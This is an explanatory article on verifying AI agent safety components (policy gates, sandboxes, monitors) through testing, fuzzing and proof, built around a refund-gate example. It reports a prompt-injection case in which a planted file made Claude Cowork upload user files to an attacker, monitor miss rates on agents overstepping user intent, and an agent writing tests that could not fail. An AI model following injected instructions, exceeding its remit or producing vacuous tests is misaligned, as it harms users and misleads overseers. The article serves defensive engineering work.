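# How much assurance testing, fuzzing, model checking and proof give for AI safety software

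## What it means for a safety component to be correct

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model and a set of tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools let it do things like send email, edit files or issue refunds. A safety component is conventional software that limits, checks or records what an AI system does. Companies that deploy agents rely on these components because a language model tends to behave well but is not guaranteed to, and some actions, such as payments, are hard to undo.

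Someone has to decide what "correct" means for a component before testing, fuzzing, model checking or proof can supply evidence that it works as it should. Property-based testing checks a stated condition on many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of mutated inputs to find failures. Model checking searches the behaviours of a model of the system for a violation. In a proof assistant, people or AI systems state theorems and a machine checks every step of the proof. Safety engineers can then weigh the results together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a stated property in a stated setting.

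### Policy engines, sandboxes and monitors

A policy engine approves or refuses requests. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released one for general use on 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each call an agent makes to a tool and checks it against written policies before letting it through. The policies are written in a language called Cedar and sit outside the agent's own code. Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on these products, explains their appeal in *Agent Safety is a Box*. Suppose the gateway limits each refund to the purchase price and each order to one refund. Then anyone can work out the most that refunds could cost, even if an attacker has hidden instructions in the text the agent reads. The calculation holds only if every request goes through the gateway. In AWS's design, the environment in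 which the agent runs ensures this by blocking network traffic to anywhere else.

Such an environment is a sandbox, which restricts the files, network addresses and other programs that the software inside can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the containers, virtual machines and network filters that the company puts around its Claude models, and reports a case in which they failed to protect a user's files. The network filter of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's account key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter worked as its designers had intended, but its rule was too loose and allowed the upload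 because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

A monitor reviews or records what an agent does, and some monitors can stop an action before it runs. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a second language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides whether to allow the risky ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The commands in this test were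 blatantly dangerous, so the two results alone do not show that the monitor improved.

A monitor of this sort combines ordinary code with a language model. The code picks out the actions that need review, passes them to the model, reads the verdict and stops the agent after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. An engineer can specify what the code must do in every case, but nobody can fully specify the right verdict for every possible conversation, so engineers measure the model's quality by how often it is right on a sample. The four methods apply to the ordinary code. Even if that code is flawless, the monitor will let through the dangerous actions that the model wrongly approves.

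### How many safety rules ordinary code can enforce

The value of the four methods thus depends on how many of the rules people want agents to follow can be written in ordinary code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) begins with 80 benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to judge the security and safety of agents. Most contain no checkable rule, since 61% state no requirement at all and another 24% give only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without explaining "unsafe". Five state checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five concern agents with a narrow job, such as airline customer service.

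The researchers then sorted the requirements for three agents (an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant) by whether a "symbolic guardrail" could enforce them. A symbolic guardrail is a check that program code carries out by deduction, without a model's judgement. Such guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, or showing a fixed confirmation dialogue. The other five needed code that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information.

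Four kinds of requirement could not be enforced: rules about tone and persona, rules against making things up, rules that prescribe the steps of a conversation, and rules that depend on common sense, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. The 74% figure is rough. A language model wrote the medical requirements because that benchmark had none, and only 34 of those 57 were enforceable, compared with 59 of 69 for the other two agents.

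When Hong and colleagues ran the agents with the rules only in the prompt, between 20% and 78% of task runs broke at least one enforceable rule, depending on the model and the test set. On the airline tasks, using a stronger model reduced the share from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. With the guardrails switched on, the share was zero, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The zero follows from how the guardrails work, since they reject every call that they classify as a violation. The same code counted the violations in the unenforced runs, so a bug in one of the checks would have gone unnoticed both with and without enforcement. The result therefore depends on the safety components being correct, which testing and proof have to establish.

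### Specification, property, oracle and boundary

A specification is a precise statement of what a component must do or must never do. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows why one is needed. The page lists the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but the policy it gives to enforce this tests whether the amount is less than 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A reader can call this a mistake only because the requirement is written next to the policy.

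Testers and provers usually work with a property, which is one testable or provable condition taken from a specification, rather than the whole specification. A well-stated property includes its own limits. For example, *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a system called OSS-Verify, which proves that a program terminates normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, for every input smaller than 64 MB and every modelled response of the operating system. A program could satisfy that property and still compute the wrong answer.

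Detecting a wrong answer requires an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an observed result is right. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes how the developer of the Axon compiler used a second version of each test program as the oracle. When the compiled program and the reference version disagreed, the cause was the remainder operation, whose machine code overwrote one of its operands before it had finished using it.

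A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A gate on tool calls is a checker, since approving a request means accepting the claim that the request is within the rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) calls a gate sound if no stream of proposed actions, even one arranged by an attacker, leads to a violation. One of its examples is a daily cap on the money an assistant may transfer to each recipient. A sound gate for that rule keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within the cap.

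Every guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee doesn't cover. For *SafeJIT*, an engine that translates programs into machine code as they run, this includes a mathematical model of the processor. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports that two bugs went undetected for a while despite a machine-checked proof, because the model's assumptions about the instruction cache and the size of the address space were too optimistic. Once the developers corrected the model, the proofs failed at the code that had to change.

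The verification boundary separates code covered by machine-checked proofs from code trusted without them. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines two formally verified cryptographic libraries and presents thirteen vulnerabilities that verification had not caught. Nine were in code outside the boundary, and the other four were inside it, in the specifications and proofs themselves.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

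A gate can err by allowing an action that breaks the rules or by refusing one that follows them. Soundness rules out only the first error. A gate that refuses everything is sound but useless, so Ray pairs soundness with transparency, which means the gate never blocks or alters an action as long as the proposed actions comply with the policy. A gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule that code can evaluate exactly, such as the cap on transfers.

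A component cannot avoid both kinds of error when its rule depends on a fallible judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. Reducing one kind then tends to increase the other. In Anthropic's monitor for auto mode, the first stage is a quick filter that wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real oversteps. A slower second check of the actions it flagged reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to the 17% mentioned above.

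Wrongly refusing a refund is also easier to correct than wrongly approving one, because the customer will complain, whereas money that has left the company may be gone. Engineers therefore often want a safety component to fail closed, which means that the surrounding system treats a crash, a timeout or an unreadable output as a refusal. A component fails open if the action goes ahead in those cases.

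Claude Code fails closed in some places and open in others. When the server that reviews actions in auto mode returns no verdict, the program denies the action, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page. Users can also add "hooks", their own small programs that run before an action and can veto it, but by default these usually fail open. Anthropic warns in the documentation that a policy hook with a crashing script or a mistyped path "lets everything through". Even a script that exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, does not stop the action; it has to exit with code 2. A recent version added a setting that makes a hook's failures block the action instead.

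When a safety component fails closed, each of its faults interrupts service. Cedar's designers considered refusing a request whenever any policy produced an error, but decided to skip the faulty policy instead, because otherwise an application running well on 100 policies might refuse everyone after somebody added a broken 101st. As a result, a prohibition that produces an error is not enforced unless the application checks the error report and makes its own decision.

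### The refund gate

The AWS policy limits each refund separately, so an agent could issue a hundred refunds of $499 in one day without breaking it. Suppose a shop wants a stricter rule, that the refunds its customer-service agent gets approved must total no more than $500 a day.

The shop's engineers build a refund gate, a short piece of ordinary code between the agent and the payment system. Each request contains an order number, stored as a 32-bit integer, and an amount, stored as text. The gate converts the text to a number and looks up the total it has already approved that day. If that total plus the new amount is at most $500, the gate records the refund and returns "approve"; otherwise it returns "refuse". A separate program, the caller, sends the request to the gate and releases the money if the gate returns "approve".

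The example contains four faults, all of which let through refunds that the shop wants refused:

- (a) A malformed amount crashes the parser, the part of the gate that turns text into a number, and the caller treats the crash as approval.
- (b) The gate can check two requests before it has recorded either. Two refunds of $300 that arrive together can both pass, although they add up to $600.
- (c) A programmer left a test bypass in the code. For one particular order number out of 2<sup>32</sup>, about 4.3 billion, the gate approves any amount.
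- (d) The specification forgets store credit. The shop means its limit to cover credit as well as money, but the written rule mentions only money, and the gate follows the written rule.

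## Property-based testing and what a run without failures shows

The shop's engineers could test the refund gate on hand-picked examples. If the gate has approved nothing yet that day, a refund of $499 should pass and one of $501 should not. Such tests cover only the cases someone thought of. In property-based testing, a library chooses the inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented the library that made the method popular, which was about 300 lines of code for the programming language Haskell. The most widely used library today is Hypothesis, for Python. In 2026 its developers released a collection of 28,928 property-based tests from 1,529 code repositories.

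### From a property to a small counterexample

For the refund gate, the property could be that the refunds approved in one day never total more than $500. The engineer then writes a generator, which is code that produces random inputs, in this case an order number between 0 and 2<sup>32</sup> − 1 and an amount written as text. The library calls the gate on each input, and an oracle checks the result against the property. QuickCheck ran 100 tests by default, which Claessen and Hughes called "a rather arbitrary number", and Hypothesis has the same default.

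A random input that breaks a property is often large, and most of it has nothing to do with the fault. The library shrinks the input by trying simpler variants, keeping any that still fail, and stopping when it finds no simpler variant that fails. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, added a version of shrinking while developing a printing library, because large counterexamples took too long to understand.

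A poor generator can make a test nearly worthless without causing any failures. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an element into an ordered list. They generated random lists and discarded the unordered ones, and the function passed all 100 tests. But 49 of the lists were empty and 32 had a single element, so only 19 tests used a longer list. Every list of one element is in order, but only half of the random lists of two elements are, and longer lists are in order even less often. Claessen and Hughes recommended a generator that builds ordered lists directly. Tests of the refund gate could have a similar problem. If the generator picked amounts evenly between zero and a million dollars, only one request in 2,000 would be small enough to approve, and the tests would rarely check a sum.

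Lampropoulos and Hicks measured how much the generator affects whether testing finds bugs. They planted bugs in the rules that model machines use to keep secret data from influencing public results, and searched for violations. Plain random generation almost always failed to find any, even after a long time. A tool that combined property-based testing with fuzzing often found them within seconds to minutes. Carefully tuned generators were faster still, but writing them required a detailed understanding of the machines.

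### Testing sequences of operations

The refund gate's answer depends on what it has already approved that day, so a test that starts afresh with every request cannot check the daily limit. Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* describes how to test such components. The engineer lists the component's operations, and the library runs random sequences of them. Each operation also updates a simple model, and the test checks that the component's behavior matches the model. For the gate, the model could be a single variable that holds the total approved that day.

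Suppose a programmer checked each refund against the $500 limit but forgot to add the earlier ones. A random sequence of thirty refunds might expose the mistake, and shrinking could then reduce the sequence to two refunds, one of $500 and one of $0.01.

In the example from the Hypothesis documentation, the component is a small database and the model is a Python dictionary. If someone removes the line that deletes values from the dictionary, Hypothesis finds a disagreement and prints a five-step program: create a key, create a value, save it, delete it, compare. The mistake here is in the model, but the disagreement shows only that one side is wrong, so a person has to work out which.

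Engineers can add failures in the system's environment to the random operations. According to *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, the team behind ShardStore, part of the S3 storage service, combined property-based tests with simulated hardware failures. A similar test of the refund gate could make the storage fail just as the gate records a refund. But Hypothesis runs the operations one after another, so such a test would miss fault (b), which needs two requests at the same moment.

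### The 3/N bound

When every test passes, simple statistics limit how often the component can fail. Let *p* be the probability that it decides a randomly drawn request wrongly. One test then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05

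*N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*. Any higher failure rate would have produced a run without failures less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*N*. The 95% is the long-run reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this particular component meets the bound, which also depends on what was known about the component beforehand.

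The default of 100 tests bounds the failure rate at 3%, which is far too weak for a component that guards payments. For a policy engine that judges each request separately and has passed 3 million tests, the bound is one in a million. If the engine handles 10 million requests a day, the tests cannot rule out about ten wrong decisions a day, though it may make none.

Bringing the figure down to one wrong decision a day takes 30 million passes, and bringing it down to one a year takes about 11 billion. In general, if the engineers will tolerate one error in a given number of decisions, they need three times that many passes. They also have to start counting again after each change to the code, because the earlier passes came from a different program.

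### Inputs, independence and the oracle

The bound applies to real use only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as real inputs. Claessen and Hughes noted in 2000 that testers can infer the time between failures when their inputs match the "operational profile", the distribution of actual data. Hypothesis's *Domain and distribution* explains that the library is designed to find a failing input as quickly as possible, not to produce a uniform or realistic distribution. For example, it favours the ends of a range and copies parts of earlier inputs so that two fields sometimes hold the same value. These are good ways to find bugs, but after a run without failures, the 3/*N* bound describes the failure rate on Hypothesis's own mixture of inputs, which may be higher or lower than the rate on customers' requests.

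A mismatch of known size between the tests and real use has a calculable effect on the bound. Suppose that no request is more than *k* times as likely in real use as in the tests. The failure rate in real use is then at most *k* times the rate in the tests, and the bound becomes 3*k*/*N*. If some refunds are ten times as common among customers as among the test inputs, and no refund exceeds that ratio, the bound is ten times weaker.

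With an attacker, *k* can be very large. A failure rate is an average over many requests, but someone who has found one request that the gate wrongly approves will send that request every time. Attackers can often choose an agent's requests through hidden instructions. An agent that keeps varying a refused request until something gets through would also search for gaps, without anyone intending harm. A low average failure rate therefore gives little assurance about a component that has to withstand such searches and repeated requests.

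The tests must also be independent of one another. Hypothesis breaks this condition when it reuses parts of earlier inputs. Stateful tests break it too, which is easier to overlook. By default Hypothesis runs 100 sequences of up to 50 steps, but the steps within a sequence share a history, so they don't count as 5,000 independent tests. For example, if the first refund of the day fills the limit, the remaining 49 steps mostly repeat the same refusal. Only the sequences can count as independent, so *N* is at most 100 and the bound is 3% of sequences.

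Finally, the oracle has to detect wrong results. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function whose test checks only that the output is in order. A function that loses some elements would pass. The property proposed above for the refund gate has the same weakness, because a gate that refuses every request never exceeds $500. Comparing each decision with a model would detect this fault, since the model also determines which refunds the gate should approve.

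Claessen and Hughes found that the errors their tests exposed were divided roughly evenly among the generators, the specifications and the programs. Developers are more likely to notice an oracle that is too strict than one that is too lax, because only a failing test gives them a reason to investigate. The bound covers only the kinds of failure that the oracle can detect, however many tests pass.

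### One order number in four billion

Fault (c) of the refund gate is the leftover test bypass for one order number out of 2<sup>32</sup>. Suppose the generator picks order numbers uniformly and every test asks for more than $500, so that a single hit exposes the fault. The chance of at least one hit in 10 million tests is

1 − (1 − 1/2<sup>32</sup>)<sup>10,000,000</sup> ≈ 10,000,000 / 2<sup>32</sup> ≈ 0.0023,

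or about 0.23%. The engineers would almost certainly see a clean run. They could correctly conclude that the gate fails on fewer than 3 in 10 million uniformly chosen order numbers, since the true rate is about 2 in 10 billion. If nobody knows about the bypass, the shop may never lose a cent through it.

A former employee who remembers the number can use it in every request. The number is then 2<sup>32</sup> times as likely to appear as in the tests, and the bound 3*k*/*N* is about 1,300. Since no probability can exceed 1, the 10 million passes put no limit on this person's chance of success. The bound drops below 1 only after about 12.9 billion tests, which is also how many the engineers would need for a 95% chance of hitting the number.

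Trying every order number once would require fewer tests, about 4.3 billion, and would take 72 minutes at a million calls a second. This works only because the bypass ignores the amount. If the bypass also required one particular amount between a cent and $1,000, there would be 100,000 times as many combinations, and the search would take nearly 14 years.

A library that looks at the code can do much better than uniform sampling. According to its *Changelog*, Hypothesis has collected constants from the program's source code since April 2025 and sometimes used them as inputs. If the programmer wrote the order number directly into the gate's Python code, Hypothesis may well try it within a modest number of tests. This doesn't help if the code reads the number from a configuration file or compares only a scrambled form of it. To save time, the library also ignores large files and files with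 many constants.

### What such tests find in practice

Most programming mistakes are much easier to trigger than fault (c). Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and sorted their property-based tests into 12 categories. For 40 of the projects they also ran mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program and records which tests detect them. On average, each property-based test detected about 50 times as many of these changes as the average unit test, which checks a piece of code on fixed examples. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that a collection contained an item were over 19 times as effective as the other kinds of property-based test.

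The comparison is per test, and one property-based test runs the code on many inputs, so some of the advantage comes from volume. Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs and found that 76% of the changes the tests caught showed up within the first 20. A fault must affect about 14% of inputs to have a 95% chance of appearing that early, and a fault that affects one input in a thousand has only a 2% chance. The result is good evidence that a short run catches blatant mistakes, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

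Writing the properties takes time and knowledge of the code, and AI agents can now do much of this work. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, instructed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to read Python code and its documentation, propose properties, write Hypothesis tests and run them. When a test failed, the agent had to judge whether the fault was in the code or the test, and write a report only if it was in the code. The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 packages, 30 picked by hand and 70 drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It produced 984 bug reports for about $5,500.

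Many of the reports were wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed 50, drawn at random from the 80% that the model had scored highest in a separate grading step. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting to the maintainers. The other 44% were false alarms (95% confidence interval 30% to 58%). The share of false alarms among all 984 reports is probably higher, since the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases (kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement), so the judgment that a bug is real is itself somewhat subjective. Under a stricter scoring scheme, 18 of the 21 reports with full marks were real.

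The researchers sent five of the bugs to maintainers, who merged three of the fixes. One was for a function in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, that sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution with no negative values. Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter and sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. Its maintainers replied that this was intended because the function can use the older Julian calendar, so the agent had tested a reasonable property that the code was never meant to have.

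The agent also wrote tests that could not fail. A later account, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, describes a test that passed at first because the agent had wrapped all of it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this when it reviewed its own work, removed the wrapper and found a bug. Without that review, the test would have kept passing no matter how many inputs it ran.

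Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the compilers GCC and Clang. They examined 30 of the 627 distinct test failures and found that 9 came from real faults. This 30% is not comparable with the 56% above, which covers only failures that the agent had already judged to be bugs. The researchers then filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. By the time the study appeared, maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136 reports and rejected 3.

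One of the failures involved cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual page and compared the model's schedule with the program's. For a job meant to run every second day from Sunday, the program also listed midnight on Monday. Nothing crashed, so only a test that checked against the documented schedule could have caught this. Across the ten programs, 78% of the agent's tests checked properties stated in the documentation. An agent that took its properties from the refund gate's written rule would miss fault (d), because that rule doesn't mention store credit.

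## Fuzzing and the risk that remains when it finds nothing more

Property-based testing requires a person or an AI agent to write a property and a generator. A fuzzer can start with just the program, a few sample inputs and a harness, a short piece of code that passes each input to the part of the program under test. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes more than a thousand open-source projects for free, most of them every day. By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to Görz, Schilling and colleagues in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2026).

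### The fuzzing loop

The simplest fuzzers send a program random data and wait for it to crash. Most random data fails the program's first checks, so the deeper code hardly runs. Modern fuzzers such as AFL++ and libFuzzer are coverage-guided. The compiler adds instructions that record which branches of the program each run takes, and the fuzzer uses this record to decide which inputs to build on. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe two fuzzers of this kind, which repeat roughly the same four steps:

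1. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, which at first contains only the sample inputs, or seeds.
2. It mutates the input at random, for example by flipping a bit or by deleting or copying a few bytes.
3. It runs the program on the result and reports any crash.
4. If the run took a branch that no earlier input had taken, or took one much more often, the fuzzer adds the new input to its collection.

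The fourth step can greatly reduce the number of guesses needed. Suppose a parser accepts a file only if it begins with four particular characters, and checks them one after another. A random guess at all four succeeds once in 256<sup>4</sup> tries, or about 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that has the right first character, because that input reaches the second check, and then has to guess only the remaining three. It needs about 4 × 256, or roughly a thousand, guesses at the right positions.

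### Sanitizers

A fuzzer's standard oracle is that the program must not crash. In languages such as C and C++, this misses many serious errors, because a program can write past the end of a block of memory, damage other data and keep running. A sanitizer is a compiler feature that adds checks to the program to expose such errors. The best-known one, AddressSanitizer, stops the program and reports an error when the program accesses memory it should not.

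Sanitizers rarely raise false alarms. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used AddressSanitizer to check memory errors that its AI models had found. All 112 bugs that the company had earlier reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real.

The same check works for an image decoder and a database because it does not depend on what either program is for, which is also why it cannot detect a wrong answer. Sanitizers would add little to a refund gate written in Python, since Python prevents most memory errors. The fuzzer would look for unhandled exceptions there.

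### Where fuzzing and property-based testing merge

A fuzzer typically looks for crashes, while a property-based test looks for violations of a stated property. The fuzzer mutates raw bytes instead of drawing structured values from a generator, and it runs for much longer, often for hours or even years.

Engineers can combine these features. A failed assertion counts as a crash, so a fuzzer will search for violations of any property that an engineer asserts in the harness. Conversely, the ShardStore team at AWS used code coverage to guide the inputs of its property-based tests.

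*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* also describes a test of a version of the Aurora database that splits its data. Engineers ran large numbers of random queries on this version, ran the same queries on the version that doesn't split its data, and compared the answers. This method, called differential random testing, detects wrong answers without anyone having to specify the right ones, but it misses mistakes that both versions share.

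### What a fuzzer finds in the refund gate

Fault (a) is an ideal target for fuzzing. The harness passes text to the gate's parser, and the fuzzer mutates a valid amount such as "20.00" into "20..00", "-2" or a string of control characters. Within seconds, it would probably find an input that crashes the parser. But the report would show only the crash, so an engineer who doesn't know that the caller treats a crash as approval might put off the repair.

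Fault (c), the bypass for one order number, is harder to reach. If the gate compares the whole number at once, a nearly correct guess takes the same branch as a bad one, so the fuzzer gets no feedback. Some fuzzers get around this by recording the values a program compares and copying them into later inputs. AFL++ has such a mode, so it might well find the order number.

Even then the fuzzer would report nothing. It would keep the input for reaching a new branch, but the gate would approve the $10,000 without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about software in general: logic bugs, in which a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

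The engineers can fix this by adding the daily limit to the harness as an assertion. The fuzzer would then report the bypass the first time an input reached it with a large enough amount. Without that assertion, a month of crash-free fuzzing would give no evidence about whether the gate makes the right decisions.

### Estimating the risk after a clean run

At some point the fuzzer stops finding crashes, and someone has to decide whether to keep it running. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method for this from ecologists, who use the species they have seen only once to estimate how much they have yet to see. In fuzzing, a "species" is any behaviour that the tools can tell apart, such as the path an input takes through the program and whether it ends in a crash. The estimate is

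chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / inputs run

Suppose the shop's engineers run 10 million inputs and 12 behaviours appear exactly once. The estimate is 12 / 10,000,000, or 1.2 in a million, which is about one new behaviour per 830,000 further inputs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the formula to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

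The formula works because a behaviour seen only once could easily have been missed. Let *p* be the probability that an input shows a particular behaviour. The chance of seeing it exactly once in *N* independent inputs is *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. Dividing by *N* leaves *p* × (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. The chance that the behaviour does not appear in the first *N* inputs but appears in the next one is *p* × (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. These two numbers are almost equal for a rare behaviour, and both are close to zero for a common one. When each is summed over all behaviours, the expected number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by *N*, is therefore close to the chance that the next input shows a new one.

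Böhme tried this on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer's display gave the opposite impression, because it showed 18 minutes since the last new path at 12 hours but only 31 seconds at 24 hours.

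A new kind of crash is also a new behaviour, so the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash. The bound is loose because most new behaviours are harmless. If the 10 million inputs were independent and none crashed, the 3/*N* rule limits the crash rate to 0.3 in a million with 95% confidence, which is lower than the estimate of 1.2 in a million. The estimate adds a measure of how much the fuzzer has left to explore.

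As with random testing, both figures apply only to the tester's own mix of inputs, not to an attacker's.

### Why an adaptive fuzzer biases the estimate

The calculation assumes that the probability of each behaviour stays the same throughout the run, but a coverage-guided fuzzer is designed to change it. Suppose the gate's parser crashes only on an amount that contains both a second decimal point and a letter. At first the fuzzer has to produce both by chance in one mutation. Once it has kept an input with two decimal points, it only needs to add a letter, and the crash becomes far more likely. The millions of earlier inputs still count in the denominator although they had almost no chance of causing the crash, so the estimate is too low, and so is the 3/*N* bound.

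Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators made for fuzzers without feedback "systematically and substantially" understate residual risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may need a run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach it. Böhme et al. proposed two new kinds of estimator to correct for this.

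In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested estimators of both kinds on eight widely used programs. One gave estimates at least 100 times too low for every program. The other's were about 70 times too high on average, and those from their improved version of it were still about 30 times too high. Only the underestimates are dangerous, because they make a program look safer than it is.

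For fuzzers without feedback, the simple formula tends to err on the safe side by overestimating the risk, particularly when testers count lines or blocks of code instead of whole paths. One input can then reach hundreds of new blocks, each of which counts as seen exactly once. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the hundredth input raises the number of such blocks from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated "probability" to 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached these blocks, which gives 3 in 100. In tests on four programs with known crashes, this improved estimate was still roughly 40 to 350 times higher than the actual chance of finding a crash, mainly because most new code contains no bug.

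The estimates are accurate enough to help engineers decide which of several programs to fuzz for longer, but these errors are too large for anyone to quote "1.2 in a million" as a safety component's failure rate.

### The cost of the next bug

A longer run lowers the risk, but each further reduction takes much more machine time than the last. Böhme and Falk ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They found that discovering linearly more bugs in a given time takes exponentially more machines. If each doubling of machine time finds one more bug, finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as much machine time.

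This is because bugs differ widely in how easily a random input triggers them. If one remaining bug turns up once in a million inputs, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on, each doubling of the number of inputs brings about one more bug within reach. Extra machines help much more with finding the same bugs again. With 512 machines instead of one, the fuzzer would need less than a minute to expose vulnerabilities that had taken it 5 hours and 40 minutes. Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of extra machines from the records of ordinary runs and assumed that the machines would share their work perfectly, so the number of machines needed in practice is probably higher.

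The rule is partly good news for defenders, because an attacker who uses the same fuzzer with twice the budget will find little that the defenders missed. But it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches differently.

### Flaws that outlived years of fuzzing

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects and found that sessions found bugs less often as fuzzing continued. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, the second in 20%, and the 26th in just under 5%. The share then settled at around 2.2% and stayed above zero in most sessions, even after thousands of them. At that rate, a typical project with one session a day would have about eight sessions a year that find a bug. New code probably introduced some of these bugs, since the share of code that the fuzzer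 reached had changed in 80% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of the others.

Other bugs had been there all along in code that the fuzzers never ran. *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that a GitHub researcher found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework, in December 2024. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, but its harnesses reached only about 19% of the code. In another case, the fuzzing setup left out a vulnerable library that two popular document viewers install by default. Some projects fail to build on OSS-Fuzz, so they are not fuzzed, though their developers may believe they are protected. Better harnesses help, as Google (2024) showed when it reported 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours, after AI-written harnesses reached more of the code.

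A fuzzer can run every line of code and still miss a bug. GitHub describes a function that a fuzzer had run 1,910 times without a failure, although it divides by zero when one field of the request equals 4,312. Every line had already run, so code coverage could not guide the fuzzer to that value. Fuzzers also limit input size and run length to save time. One known bug needs an input of more than two gigabytes, and another took 12 hours to trigger in a demonstration.

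In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library that is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. The flaw causes an error only when a file contains far more of one element than any normal video does, so a fuzzer could run the faulty code many times without triggering the error. AddressSanitizer detects the error, so the fuzzers had a suitable oracle but lacked the right input. The researchers did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

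The oldest flaw they described was 27 years old and let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Their account doesn't mention fuzzing, so the flaw is weaker evidence on this point.

They also ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five grades of severity, and it gained complete control over what ten fully patched programs did next. Coverage varies widely between OSS-Fuzz projects, so some of these flaws were probably in code that no fuzzer had reached. Either way, the projects had been on OSS-Fuzz for years and still had crashes that another method could find in a single attempt.

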